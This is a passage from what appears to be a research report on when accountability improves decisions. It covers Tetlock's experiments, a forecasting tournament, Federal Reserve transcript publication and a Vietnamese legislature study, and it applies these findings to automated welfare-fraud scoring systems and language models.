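The requirements that people get early notice and not know the audience's views come directly from the experiments described above. The other requirements concern what preparation will satisfy the audience. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) points out that people will work on being funny if their audience rewards funny explanations. Similarly, a person facing a badly informed audience can prepare a superficial reason and expect it to be accepted.

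Lerner and Tetlock write that decision-makers who think an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or lose interest in the task. An official who regards a newspaper as an enemy may therefore respond to its questions about his scoring system by defending the system harder, even if the questions are good. This effect depends on whether the official believes the newspaper has a right to ask, even if he is wrong.

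These conditions are hard to meet all at once. Tetlock told Beck that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and that most forms do not improve judgement. Elected politicians, for instance, spend a lot of time with pollsters to learn their audience's views. They also often have to defend policies they have already announced, which encourages bolstering.

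Officials ought to know what standards they have to meet, and an agency could hardly keep its criteria secret from its own staff. The requirement of unknown views is compatible with this, because Tetlock concealed the audience's position on each issue from his participants, not what would count as a good argument. A supervisor can tell caseworkers that she wants fewer needless investigations and sound reasons for each one without revealing how she would decide a particular file. She loses the benefit of keeping her views unknown if her staff learn over time that she always sides with the investigators.

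Early notice is difficult for a different reason. An automated decision system involves many decisions, and the people who make the early ones may not expect to answer for them. If a city waits until its model is ready for a pilot to invite questions, the designers have already chosen the data and features, and the managers have spent the money. Nearly everyone involved then has a past decision to defend. A review that starts before anyone has settled on a model would come closer to the conditions under which Tetlock found self-criticism, provided the reviewers had not revealed their own preferences.

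### Process accountability and outcome accountability

An audience can also choose what to judge. People may have to answer for how they decided, for example by showing that they consulted the right evidence (process accountability), or for how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Prat's model already gave reason to think that an audience may do harm if it sees an official's choice without learning whether it was right. Experimenters have studied the slightly different question of which kind of accountability makes people think better.

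Researchers had long favoured judging people on their process rather than their outcomes. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which outcome accountability made people cling to losing investments, think in less complex ways and pay less attention. One of the earlier experimenters said that telling people to get good results guides them about as much as shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. The abstract of the chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* also begins with experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging the process, then turns to blind spots in that research.

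Tetlock and Mellers describe practical problems with judging intelligence analysts by their results. It seems unfair to blame an analyst for events she could not have foreseen, and doing so may lead her to stick to the consensus view. People can also manipulate measures of results. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only when earnings rose from one year to the next, adjusted the timing of shipments to produce a steady rise, at a cost to the company. Analysts could likewise improve their accuracy scores by choosing easier questions.

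Judging the process also has weaknesses. Staff may turn the process into a ritual, or spend their energy convincing superiors that they are rigorous instead of understanding the world. A dissenter who turns out to be right gets little credit if her colleagues thought her methods were defective. These objections are about as plausible as the objections to the alternative, so the choice depends on evidence.

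#### The forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues tested both kinds of accountability over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. Earlier experiments mostly lasted a single session. The 1,850 participants were mostly male and highly educated, and they could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. All received the same forecasting training, and the experimenters then randomly assigned them to three groups.

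The outcome group received scores and rankings for accuracy alone. The process group received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of it depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each person's written reasons were. A hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

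The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gave 75% to an event that occurred scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2, and answering 50% every time scores 0.5.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages:

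| Group | Brier score | Equivalent constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to give to what actually happened, on every yes-or-no question, to earn each score. The outcome group did best, and its lead over the process group grew over the course of each question and over the season. The difference was smaller for individual forecasters, and on a second measure of accuracy it was significant only when the analysis separated early questions from late ones.

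The process group, which had to answer for its reasoning, made somewhat worse forecasts but wrote more persuasive comments. Raters revised their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading a comment by the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. When a comment led to a revision, the average gain in accuracy was about the same whichever group had written it, so the process group's comments improved other people's forecasts more often. But an audience that judged the groups' accuracy by their explanations would have ranked the less accurate group higher.

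This is unusually direct evidence that stated reasons and decisions can respond differently to accountability, but the two groups also received different feedback. Outcome forecasters got an accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. Process forecasters learned what had happened but did not see a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore come from learning from feedback rather than from expecting to be judged. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that they had only one chance to design each system and that a better way of scoring process might have improved the results.

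The outcome group also may not have been accountable in the sense used here. These forecasters were scored on their results, but nobody judged their explanations and they did not have to defend a low score. Their success supports measuring results, and only indirectly supports making people justify themselves.

The tournament's comparison with forecasters who were not accountable at all is less reliable. They scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a comparable group accountable for outcomes, a much larger gap than any in the table. But Chang and colleagues say that the participants were not well matched. The unaccountable forecasters had no training, although this probably matters little, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did as well as trained ones. They also received no feedback, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of missing feedback from the effect of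 missing accountability.

#### Better decisions or different mistakes

Geopolitical forecasting suits outcome accountability because every question in the tournament had a clear answer within months. Public agencies often wait much longer to learn how their decisions turned out, or learn only part of the outcome.

Even when results are visible, accountability may only change which mistakes people make. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons. In ambiguous cases, each has to decide how much evidence is enough to raise the alarm. An analyst who fears blame for missing a weapons programme will raise the alarm on weak evidence. She will miss fewer programmes but accuse more innocent countries, without getting any better at telling which countries are building weapons.

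A city council that demands to know why fraud went undetected can have the same effect on investigators, or on the managers who set a model's threshold. They would catch more fraud, but more honest applicants would be investigated. This counts as discipline only if the old balance between missing fraud and investigating honest applicants was wrong, which can't be judged from the number of frauds detected alone.

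### How well the early results have held

Chang and colleagues note that most earlier experiments took place in one sitting, on stable tasks for which the experimenters already knew the right answer and the best way to find it. Officials often face changing tasks for which nobody knows either in advance. They also answer to several audiences at once, as Tetlock emphasised to Beck, and politicians are far more practised than students at managing impressions.

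Studies of working professionals have produced less encouraging results. In the *Do the Right Thing* experiment, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. This fits Tetlock's finding about audiences with known views and suggests that conformity is a serious risk in workplaces, where people usually have a good idea of what their superiors and clients want.

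The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction* (2000) reports an experiment in which 112 people made the kind of predictions clinicians make about patients. Accountability made their confidence more appropriate in some conditions but had no relation to their accuracy. Tetlock and Kim had found that accountability improved both. The two experiments used different tasks, so the later one does not refute the earlier, but it does show that people can become more realistic about their judgement without becoming more accurate.

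Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, found 57 empirical studies of accountability in organisations published since 1998. They restate Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that people typically judge better when they learn early that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. But they describe the overall results as mixed, and cite earlier research that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, squandered resources and flawed performance evaluations. They recommend studying which circumstances change the effect, and whether too little and too much accountability are both harmful.

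The review by Hall and colleagues repeats an earlier conclusion but does not replicate it, and many of the studies it discusses measured other things, such as job satisfaction and tension at work. The best-supported finding of the early research is that merely telling people they will have to justify themselves does not reliably improve their decisions. Experiments on quite different tasks, by several groups of researchers, support this finding. The evidence that the favourable conditions make decisions more accurate is narrower, and much of it comes from Tetlock and his co-authors.

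### People who decide with a machine's advice

An official who receives a recommendation from an automated decision system may also have to explain why she followed it without checking, if it was wrong, or why she trusted her own judgment over it, if it was right. Accountability could therefore make her examine the recommendation more carefully or make her defer to it to avoid blame.

The experiments on known audiences suggest that an employee's review of an automated recommendation depends a good deal on what she thinks her managers want. If they have praised the system and track how often staff depart from it, she knows the acceptable answer before she opens the file. She might study the file at length and still agree with the recommendation, since the students in Tetlock's experiment moved towards their partner's views only after thinking about the issue.

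Process accountability may add to this pressure if following the system is part of the official procedure. Chang and colleagues explain that conforming to standard practice is politically prudent, because someone whose decision turns out badly can say she followed the guidelines. They contrast this with a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which they say showed that pilots improvised better during periods of change under outcome accountability than under process accountability. This is encouraging for anyone who wants staff to depart from a routine when it stops working, but improvising is a different skill from noticing that a machine's advice is wrong in a case that looks normal.

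The dilution experiments suggest that greater willingness to override a program does not necessarily improve decisions either. Suppose that the program's score is the most informative item in a file, as the hours of study were for Robert. An official who feels obliged to consider everything in the file may check the score conscientiously and still let irrelevant details lead her to reject a correct recommendation.

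In a hypothetical test with 100 claims, a program recommends the right decision on 80 and the wrong one on 20.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who accept everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Officials who expect to justify themselves | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 76 |

The accountable officials catch more than half of the program's mistakes but still make four fewer correct decisions. An experimenter who counted only the caught mistakes would conclude that accountability succeeded. The comparison could reverse if a wrong recommendation did much more harm than a wrong override, so the experimenter would also need to state how much harm each kind of mistake does.

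The order in which an official does things may matter as much as the audience. Tetlock and colleagues found that people with an audience defended a position once they had marked it on a scale. Some offices might ask an official to record her decision before seeing the program's, so that the recommendation cannot influence her, but she may then treat a conflicting recommendation as criticism to answer. If she instead wrote down the considerations on each side and decided only after seeing the recommendation, she would be following the order that produced self-criticism in the experiment.

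## Institutions observed before and after they opened to the public

Experimenters can rarely control whether a central bank or a parliament has an audience, as they can with a student. But a few institutions have come under wider scrutiny in ways that allow a fair comparison of before and after. Of these, economists have most closely studied the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main interest rate in the United States.

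### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The committee's 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional banks. All join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one meeting. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while a congressman was attacking the Federal Reserve for its secrecy, most members learned that the archives held typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and it later extended this policy to new ones.

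Researchers can therefore compare what officials said when they thought no outsider would ever know with what they said after learning that outsiders would. The members had not asked for the change, and few expected it. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had told Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how the committee's meetings worked under Greenspan. Members first gave views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing, while Greenspan said little. In the strategy discussion that followed, he proposed an interest rate and the others responded. The committee then voted, and the Fed published the votes both before and after 1993.

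#### Fewer objections to the chairman

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal. Voting members objected to his proposed rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time (corrected from 28% and 34% in the original article). Only 7.5% of official votes were dissents, so some members objected aloud and then voted for the proposal anyway.

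Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these records to test whether publication made members less willing to object. They report that members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. They used votes as a check, because the Fed had always published them and releasing the transcripts should not have changed them. They found no change in the votes.

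*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) shows the size of the change with simple counts from the same data. The counts cover only voting members and leave out 1993.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Objections voiced | 48 (14.8%) | 27 (8.4%) |
| Objections voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 (10.8%) | 13 (4.1%) |
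| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Objections followed by a vote in favour | 27 | 16 |

Voiced objections fell by 44%, but dissenting votes, which were already public, fell by 63%. These counts are not adjusted for economic conditions, so they do not refute Meade and Stasavage's finding that publishing the transcripts did not affect votes. They do suggest that something besides the transcripts was making members agree with Greenspan. His authority may have grown over these years, and the Clinton administration was appointing new governors.

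Meade and Stasavage also found that members became less likely to say one thing and vote another, but this was because fewer members spoke up. Of those who objected aloud, 56% went on to vote with Greenspan before 1993, and 59% did afterwards.

#### Moving the argument elsewhere

Swank and colleagues propose that the real debate moved out of the recorded meeting. In their model, competent members always read the economy correctly and so never disagree. Open disagreement therefore reveals that somebody is less competent, and members who care about their reputations want to hide their disagreements. In a closed meeting, they can argue freely and then appear united in public. If the public will read the transcript, members have a reason to settle their differences beforehand in a separate meeting.

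If everyone attends this earlier meeting, publication only changes where they argue. If only some attend, they may fix a joint position before they hear what the others know, and the decision may be worse than if the committee had stayed closed. Secrecy also has a drawback in the model, because a committee eager to look united may choose an option that normally only a united committee would choose.

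Some evidence fits this account. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before each meeting to explain his leanings, and later used a board meeting the day before for the same purpose. The regional presidents took no part in these talks. Governors voiced 71% fewer objections, while presidents voiced only 29% fewer, down from 31 to 22. But Meyer arrived too late to say whether the transcripts had prompted the private talks or made them more frequent. Governors may also have objected less because the new ones agreed with Greenspan more often.

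Swank and colleagues considered whether monetary policy had simply become easier to agree on. They found little sign of this, because the committee changed its interest rate ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

### Better preparation and less argument

Counting objections can reveal conformity but not better preparation. Hansen and colleagues, including Prat, whose model predicts conformity, looked for both. They used a program to group words that tend to occur together into topics, then measured how many topics each member covered and how closely those topics matched everyone else's.

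After 1993, members spoke 30% more words in the strategy discussion but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also cited 45% more numbers. Long prepared speeches had partly replaced conversation, much as Greenspan had feared. However, some of the fall in statements may be due to light editing of the transcripts, which the Fed began after 1993 and which may have removed short interruptions.

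Averages like these could also reflect a recession or a new fashion in economics, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. A published record should matter more to a newcomer than to someone who has spent decades at the Fed, because the newcomer still has to build a reputation. The table gives the change in a newcomer's behaviour after 1993 relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

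| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data | +24% | +6% (not significant) |
| Statements made | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics, on three measures | −1% to −7% | 0% to +6% (one measure significant) |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

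In the discussion of the economy, newcomers brought more data and raised subjects that their colleagues had not. In the strategy discussion, they stated their views and otherwise kept quiet. Hansen and colleagues call the first change a "discipline effect", meaning that members put more work into preparing, but discipline in the sense used in this report would require better decisions on interest rates.

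The evidence that newcomers conformed is weaker than it may appear from the table. The program used the topics each member talked about to estimate her probability of dissent. When Hansen and colleagues used the record of voiced objections instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The falls in questions and statements are much larger, although a member may ask fewer questions because she has prepared better.

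The evidence for preparation also has a weakness. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, when nothing relevant happened. Nearly all the effects disappeared or became statistically insignificant, but the estimate for numbers cited in the discussion of the economy was again about +48%. That estimate was too imprecise to count as an effect, but newcomers may already have been citing more numbers before they knew about the transcripts. The result for time spent on data is more reliable, because its estimate in the false test had the opposite sign.

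Hansen and colleagues then asked whether newcomers contributed more on balance. They measured a member's influence by whether the topics she raised came up later in other people's remarks. After 1993, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on the measure of similarity. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity. However, Greenspan could take up a newcomer's topic to reject her view of it.

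#### What happened to interest rates

None of these studies shows that publishing the transcripts made the committee's interest rate decisions better or worse. Meade and Stasavage suggest that publication may have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate. Hansen and colleagues say that their results do not by themselves imply that policy improved.

More recent work suggests that what members said may have had little effect on decisions even before the change of 1993. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, analysed transcripts from 1966 to 1990. A summary of this research, UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), reports that the chair's preferred change in policy passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. If the chair already dominated, publication could have silenced much disagreement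 without moving interest rates very far. The discussions still shaped how members framed the options and judged the risks, so the loss of open argument could have affected decisions more gradually.

Hansen and colleagues draw a practical lesson from the difference between the two days of the Bank of England's rate-setting meetings. Committee members debate freely on the first day and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after an eight-year delay. In principle, this rewards preparation while leaving members free to think aloud, though they still have to defend in public the positions they reached in private.

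### Delegates online in Vietnam

The Fed changed its rules for everybody at once, so researchers had to find a comparison group within the committee. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) created one. They worked with VietnamNet, an online newspaper, to publicise 144 randomly selected members of Vietnam's National Assembly, out of 463 in the experiment. The newspaper gave each selected delegate a web page with a performance scorecard and transcripts of debates and of the sessions in which delegates question ministers. It updated the pages throughout one legislative session.

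Malesky and colleagues argue that parliaments in single-party states such as Vietnam let delegates bring complaints to the leadership without starting a public quarrel. A delegate's criticism of a minister may be useful to the leaders when the audience is limited, but may embarrass them if a newspaper publishes it. The researchers therefore expected that publicity might make delegates more cautious.

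Publicising delegates online had no detectable effect, on average, on how they performed. An effect appeared only where many people could read the pages. In places where about 8% of people subscribed to the internet, the level in Vietnam's two largest cities, publicised delegates asked significantly fewer questions, and their direct criticism of ministers was more than 12% below that of the other delegates.

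The random selection makes the average result fairly trustworthy, but Malesky and colleagues call the findings about internet access "more speculative". They did not assign internet access at random, and big cities differ from the countryside in many other ways, so the experiment cannot show that the number of readers made the delegates cautious.

Publicised delegates were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. The leadership, rather than voters, seems to have been responsible. It was less likely to renominate these delegates, or it put them in districts that were harder to win. The party was the audience that could impose consequences, even though the web pages were meant for the public.

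Malesky and colleagues contrast this with a pilot study in Uganda, where elections are competitive. Researchers there chose members of parliament at random for a public scorecard, and those members became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence, but it fits the idea that officials respond to whoever can end their careers.

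The Vietnamese result is also disputed. In a comment whose title begins *Sunshine works*, James Anderson of the World Bank describes the web pages as an additional spotlight on the delegates. The experiment did not open a secret chamber, so it provides little evidence about what happens when one opens.

*Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes* (Todd, Malesky and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in the same assembly, in which delegates learned what citizens thought rather than citizens learning what delegates did. These delegates prepared more for debates and were more likely to speak, although the evidence on what they said was mixed. Giving officials better information about the public may therefore produce some of the benefits that people expect from publicity.

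Neither experiment could establish whether delegates decided differently. As Todd and colleagues note, the assembly does not publish how its members vote.

### Lobbyists in public and in private

The Fed and Vietnamese studies mostly measure whether people spoke up. Daniel Naurin's *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007) focuses on the kind of reasons people gave, comparing the arguments that business lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm made in public with those they made in private. Elster's argument about hypocrisy implies that lobbyists would appeal to the public interest mainly when the public is listening.

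Naurin found that lobbyists also appealed to the public interest behind closed doors, and that publicity did not have the civilizing effect that the argument predicts. This may be because the official being lobbied is already an audience. She may have to defend her decision to colleagues or ministers, and she can't justify it to them with "this would be good for our profits." A lobbyist who wants to be useful to her will give her a better reason whether or not a journalist is present.

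His study compares public and private settings rather than following one institution through a change of rules. Lobbyists can choose which arguments to make in public and which to save for a private meeting, so publicity does not explain all of the difference between the settings. The study also covers only what lobbyists said, so it cannot show whether officials decided differently as a result.

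### How officials differ from laboratory participants

In all of these studies, the researchers could observe what people said much better than what they decided. They found some changes in speech at the Fed and in Vietnam, and little sign of the predicted change among lobbyists. None of the studies showed that publicity led to better decisions.

The Fed results resemble Tetlock's in one respect. His participants thought hardest when they did not know their audience's views, and conformed when they did. Fed newcomers brought more data and new subjects to the discussion held before Greenspan stated his position, and spoke less in the one he opened with a proposal. An official who wants to hear objections might do better to speak last.

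Tetlock's participants conformed to the person who would judge their answers. The Fed's transcripts were released to the public after five years, but the members who conformed moved towards their chairman. In Vietnam, delegates who received publicity became more careful about offending the leadership. Most laboratory experiments give a participant only one audience, whereas an official usually has one inside the institution and another outside it. Opening a meeting to outsiders can make it riskier to disagree with the insiders, because a disagreement that used to stay private may now embarrass them.

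Officials can avoid an audience in ways that a student in an experiment cannot. If a welfare office published the minutes of the meetings where it set the threshold for a scoring model, its managers could agree on a number in private beforehand and use the meeting to announce it. The minutes would then include a tidy justification but omit the argument that produced the number.

Laboratory evidence is also a reason for caution about the Fed's extra data. Tetlock and Boettger found that people who expected to justify a prediction used more of the information they had, whether or not it was relevant. A newcomer who cites more statistics may have understood the economy better, or she may have collected figures that would look good in a transcript. To tell which, researchers would have to compare members' forecasts with what the economy did, rather than just count the figures they cited.

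## Which conditions carry over from officials to machines

The students and central bankers in these studies could foresee that somebody would judge them, but a program that scores welfare applications cannot. An audience may still improve the program's decisions, because people build it, choose it and act on its output. We can find where an audience can have an effect by breaking down how accountability works on people into conditions, then looking for each condition in the machine and in the people around it.

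Lerner and Tetlock's conditions mostly describe a good audience, and they assume that the decision-maker is a person. Five other conditions are more basic. Before she decides, the decision-maker expects that she will have to explain her decision. She cares how the audience will judge her, does not know its views, can still revise her decision, and gives an account that comes from the process that produced it. The first four conditions make anticipation possible. The fifth matters mostly for correction, because an audience given an invented reason may correct the wrong thing.

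### The five conditions applied to the welfare score

Neither Amsterdam's old Fraud Scorecard nor Smart Check took any information about who would read the result, so announcing a review could not have changed any score. Designers can adjust a model to address an objection they expect, as Smart Check's designers did when they reweighted the training cases. But the adjustment reflects their guess at the time about what the audience would object to. If the council later asks about parents instead of nationality, somebody has to retrain the model.

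A deployer could add a sentence to a language model's input saying that a supervisor will review the recommendation. Experimenters can test whether that changes the output. Any change would come from the sentence, not from the supervisor. The deployer could include the sentence when nobody will review the recommendation, or leave it out when a court will.

Another condition is that the decision-maker cares about the audience's judgement. A caseworker whose decisions keep failing on appeal may lose a promotion or the respect of her colleagues, but nothing comparable can happen to a scorecard. Training penalises a model like Smart Check for its errors, but the penalty is only a number that the training procedure is designed to minimise. The procedure measures errors against the labels on past cases, so if investigators labelled those cases badly, the model will reproduce their mistakes.

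Language models are a harder case because developers commonly train them to give answers that people rate highly, so approval matters in a sense. But the raters gave their approval before any city used the model, and a tendency to give pleasing answers resembles conformity to the audience more than pre-emptive self-criticism.

A scorecard or a trained model has no information about the audience's views, but this doesn't help without the first two conditions. The designers, rather than the model, could benefit from not knowing those views. Smart Check's designers knew which gap in error rates the city would check, and while they narrowed that gap, another widened. If they had known only that outsiders would compare error rates between groups chosen later, they would have had a reason to look for other gaps themselves. A city could arrange this by publishing its standard of fairness in advance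 and letting the testers choose their comparisons once the model was final.

It is harder to keep the deployer's views out of a language model, because the deployer writes its instructions. Even a line about wanting to reduce fraud indicates which recommendation the office would welcome.

A caseworker who thinks of an objection while reading a file can change her mind before she decides. The calculation behind a score has no step for considering objections, so people have to make any revisions. Revising a scorecard is fairly easy, since an official can lower the points for a neighbourhood and work out who will gain. Revising Smart Check is harder because, as the reweighting showed, changing it can move errors from one group to another. A deployer could set up a language model to draft a recommendation, list objections and then redraft it. This looks more like human self-criticism than anything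 the other two systems can do, although the second draft might defend the recommendation better without improving it.

Some machines do better than people on the last condition. The points on a scorecard fully account for its total, and the breakdown of a Smart Check score lists the contributions that produced it. By contrast, a caseworker who says she distrusted an application because of a missing bank statement may be wrong about her own reasons.

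Experts often explain a complex model with a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate it. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk points out that a surrogate is not guaranteed to imitate the original closely enough, and that experts have to judge which parts of the original matter. The reasons a language model gives for a recommendation may be an even less accurate account of what produced it.

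| Condition | Scorecard | Smart Check | Language model | People who could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to answer before deciding | No | No | Only through its instructions | All three groups, if they hear in time |
| Cares about the judgement | No | No | Disputed | Anyone with a job, contract or reputation at stake |
| Does not know the audience's views | Yes, but to no effect | Yes, but to no effect | Unlikely, because the deployer writes the instructions | Designers, if testers hold back their comparisons; caseworkers, if managers hide their preferences |
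| Can revise before deciding | No | No | Yes, if the deployer allows redrafting | Designers before launch, managers before purchase, caseworkers on each file |
| Gives an account that comes from the deciding process | Yes | Yes, for the score | Uncertain | Partly |

One condition can therefore hold without the other. A scorecard's calculation can be explained with perfect accuracy even though no audience could have influenced it while it ran. A caseworker can decide more carefully because she fears being questioned, and then give an inaccurate account of her reasons.

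### Why anticipation has to come early

When a system uses fixed rules or a trained model, only the people involved can anticipate being held to account. Caseworkers can still anticipate an appeal on each file, but the score has already narrowed what they see. The enforcement staff who checked Smart Check's flags could remove a false alarm, but this check would not show them applications that the model had wrongly passed. Most of what an audience might want to question depends on earlier choices about the data, the features, the threshold and whether to score people at all.

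Designers make many of those choices, and one choice can affect far more people than any caseworker does. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use when deciding whether to detain people before trial. He argues that influencing such decisions across many jurisdictions used to require going through the proper legislative and judicial processes, whereas the head of the company that owns COMPAS could do it by telling engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another. A judge who expects an appeal may treat a COMPAS score more cautiously, but she cannot change how the company calculates it.

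A company like this one also answers mainly to its customers. If they ask only about price and accuracy, its designers have little reason to prepare for a defendant's objections. Purchase is therefore the second point at which expecting scrutiny matters. A manager who expects a hostile council hearing can demand test results by group, reserve the right to let outsiders examine the model, or refuse to buy it. The experiments on commitment suggest that once she has signed the contract, she may defend her decision instead of reconsidering it.

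The manager may also not understand the system she is buying. Pamuk notes that government officials often do not understand the systems they use and hire outside experts to interpret them, sometimes from the company that designed the system. When the experts come from that company, the manager can anticipate the council's questions but still has to rely on the seller for the answers.

### What the people in charge should have to justify

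An audience can influence people's decisions only if those people know what they will be asked. Binns wants justifications to appeal to principles that all reasonable people could accept, and expects this demand to work partly in advance, because a deployer that has to meet it must consider the system's ethical assumptions and the evidence for its predictions before using it. The deployer must also state the system's goal and the limits on pursuing it. For example, an office that had asked its designers simply to find as much fraud as possible would have to decide how many needless home visits it was willing to cause.

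Binns adds that a deployer may fail this test by default if all it can say about a decision is that a neural network produced it. His principles also limit what people can complain about. A tenant whom landlords used to favour for his religion cannot object to losing that advantage under a fairer scoring system.

This is pre-emptive self-criticism moved to the design stage. It is plausible, but Binns gives no evidence that deployers respond this way, only an argument that they would. Principles that everyone accepts also tend to be broad. The principle of treating people equally could support either of the conflicting fairness measures in Amsterdam, so a deployer might meet the demand without changing anything.

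Pamuk objects that Binns leaves too little room for politics. If a rational standard settles which reasons count, citizens receive justifications but have no part in deciding what makes one good. She prefers to treat justification as an actual practice, in which officials defend their policies in public and their opponents attack them. The officials may appeal to their own party's values, and not everyone has to accept what they say. Whether a justification succeeds depends on the questioning, debate and sanctions that follow.

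She distinguishes five things that someone could justify about a decision. For the welfare score, they would be roughly as follows:

1. Why it was appropriate to flag this particular applicant.
2. Why the rule that turns the applicant's details into a flag is justified.
3. Why the system predicts which applications merit investigation, and not, for example, which applicants need help with the form.
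4. How the designers trained the model to predict this, and how well it does so.
5. What the system does to relations between groups and to the distribution of benefits and burdens, such as who has to open their homes to investigators.

Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the last three, which together make up a system-level justification, partly because the first two may have no satisfying answer. The number of past addresses may turn out to predict trouble, for example, even though no one, including the model's designers, can say why. Some legal scholars conclude that officials don't have to explain such connections, since American administrative law doesn't require it. Pamuk thinks a democracy should require more. Officials can still explain what they wanted the system to achieve, what they gave up for it and who is worse off as a result, because people made those choices.

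Her other reason concerns power. A popular way to explain an individual decision is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. An applicant might learn that she would not have been investigated if she had changed address less often. This helps her next time, but it treats the outcome as her own doing and gives an unexplained system influence over where she lives. In Pamuk's own, more serious example, a child-protection program tells parents what to change to keep their child, and they have little choice but to obey, whether or not the advice makes sense.

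Pamuk also doubts that disclosing more about the model would solve the problem. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores the risk that a child will be maltreated, and staff who answer calls use the score to help decide whether to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the program is racially biased. A commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting the scores. Pamuk argues that county officials never publicly justified the choices behind the program to the families most affected, so the debate stayed among experts.

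Pamuk's proposal fits the finding that anticipation has to influence designers and managers, since it asks for reasons for the choices they make. She cites the British A-level grading algorithm as a case where such reasons helped the public hold officials responsible. But the proposal has two weaknesses as a source of discipline. First, an applicant with a wrong address on file needs an answer to the first question on the list, which a defence of the whole system won't provide. Second, Pamuk expects officials to use what they know about which justifications will persuade their audience, and Tetlock's participants conformed when they had that kind of knowledge. Appealing to the audience's views may be proper in a democracy, but it doesn't guarantee a better threshold.

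Pamuk's main concern is whether citizens can challenge power, not whether decisions improve. The same is true of Lazar, who grounds the duty to explain in legitimate authority. His argument has three steps:

- Automated systems give some people new or greater power over others. Such power is normally permissible only if they use it within proper limits and procedures (legitimacy) and have a right to it (authority), which on his view comes from the community's authorisation.
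- Legitimacy and authority depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the powerful meet these standards.
- Citizens can find this out only if the powerful can explain how they reach their decisions and who makes them.

Lazar supports the second step with a thought experiment. A town secretly selects 1,000 people at random as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't verify that he was chosen, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to give him authority has failed.

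On this account, the deployer owes its explanation mainly to the whole political community and only partly to the applicant. It need not explain every decision if it could do so on request, and explaining the system as a whole may be enough. Lazar argues that a good justification cannot replace the explanation. Even if Smart Check had picked exactly the right people, citizens would need to know how it chose them and who had authorised it.

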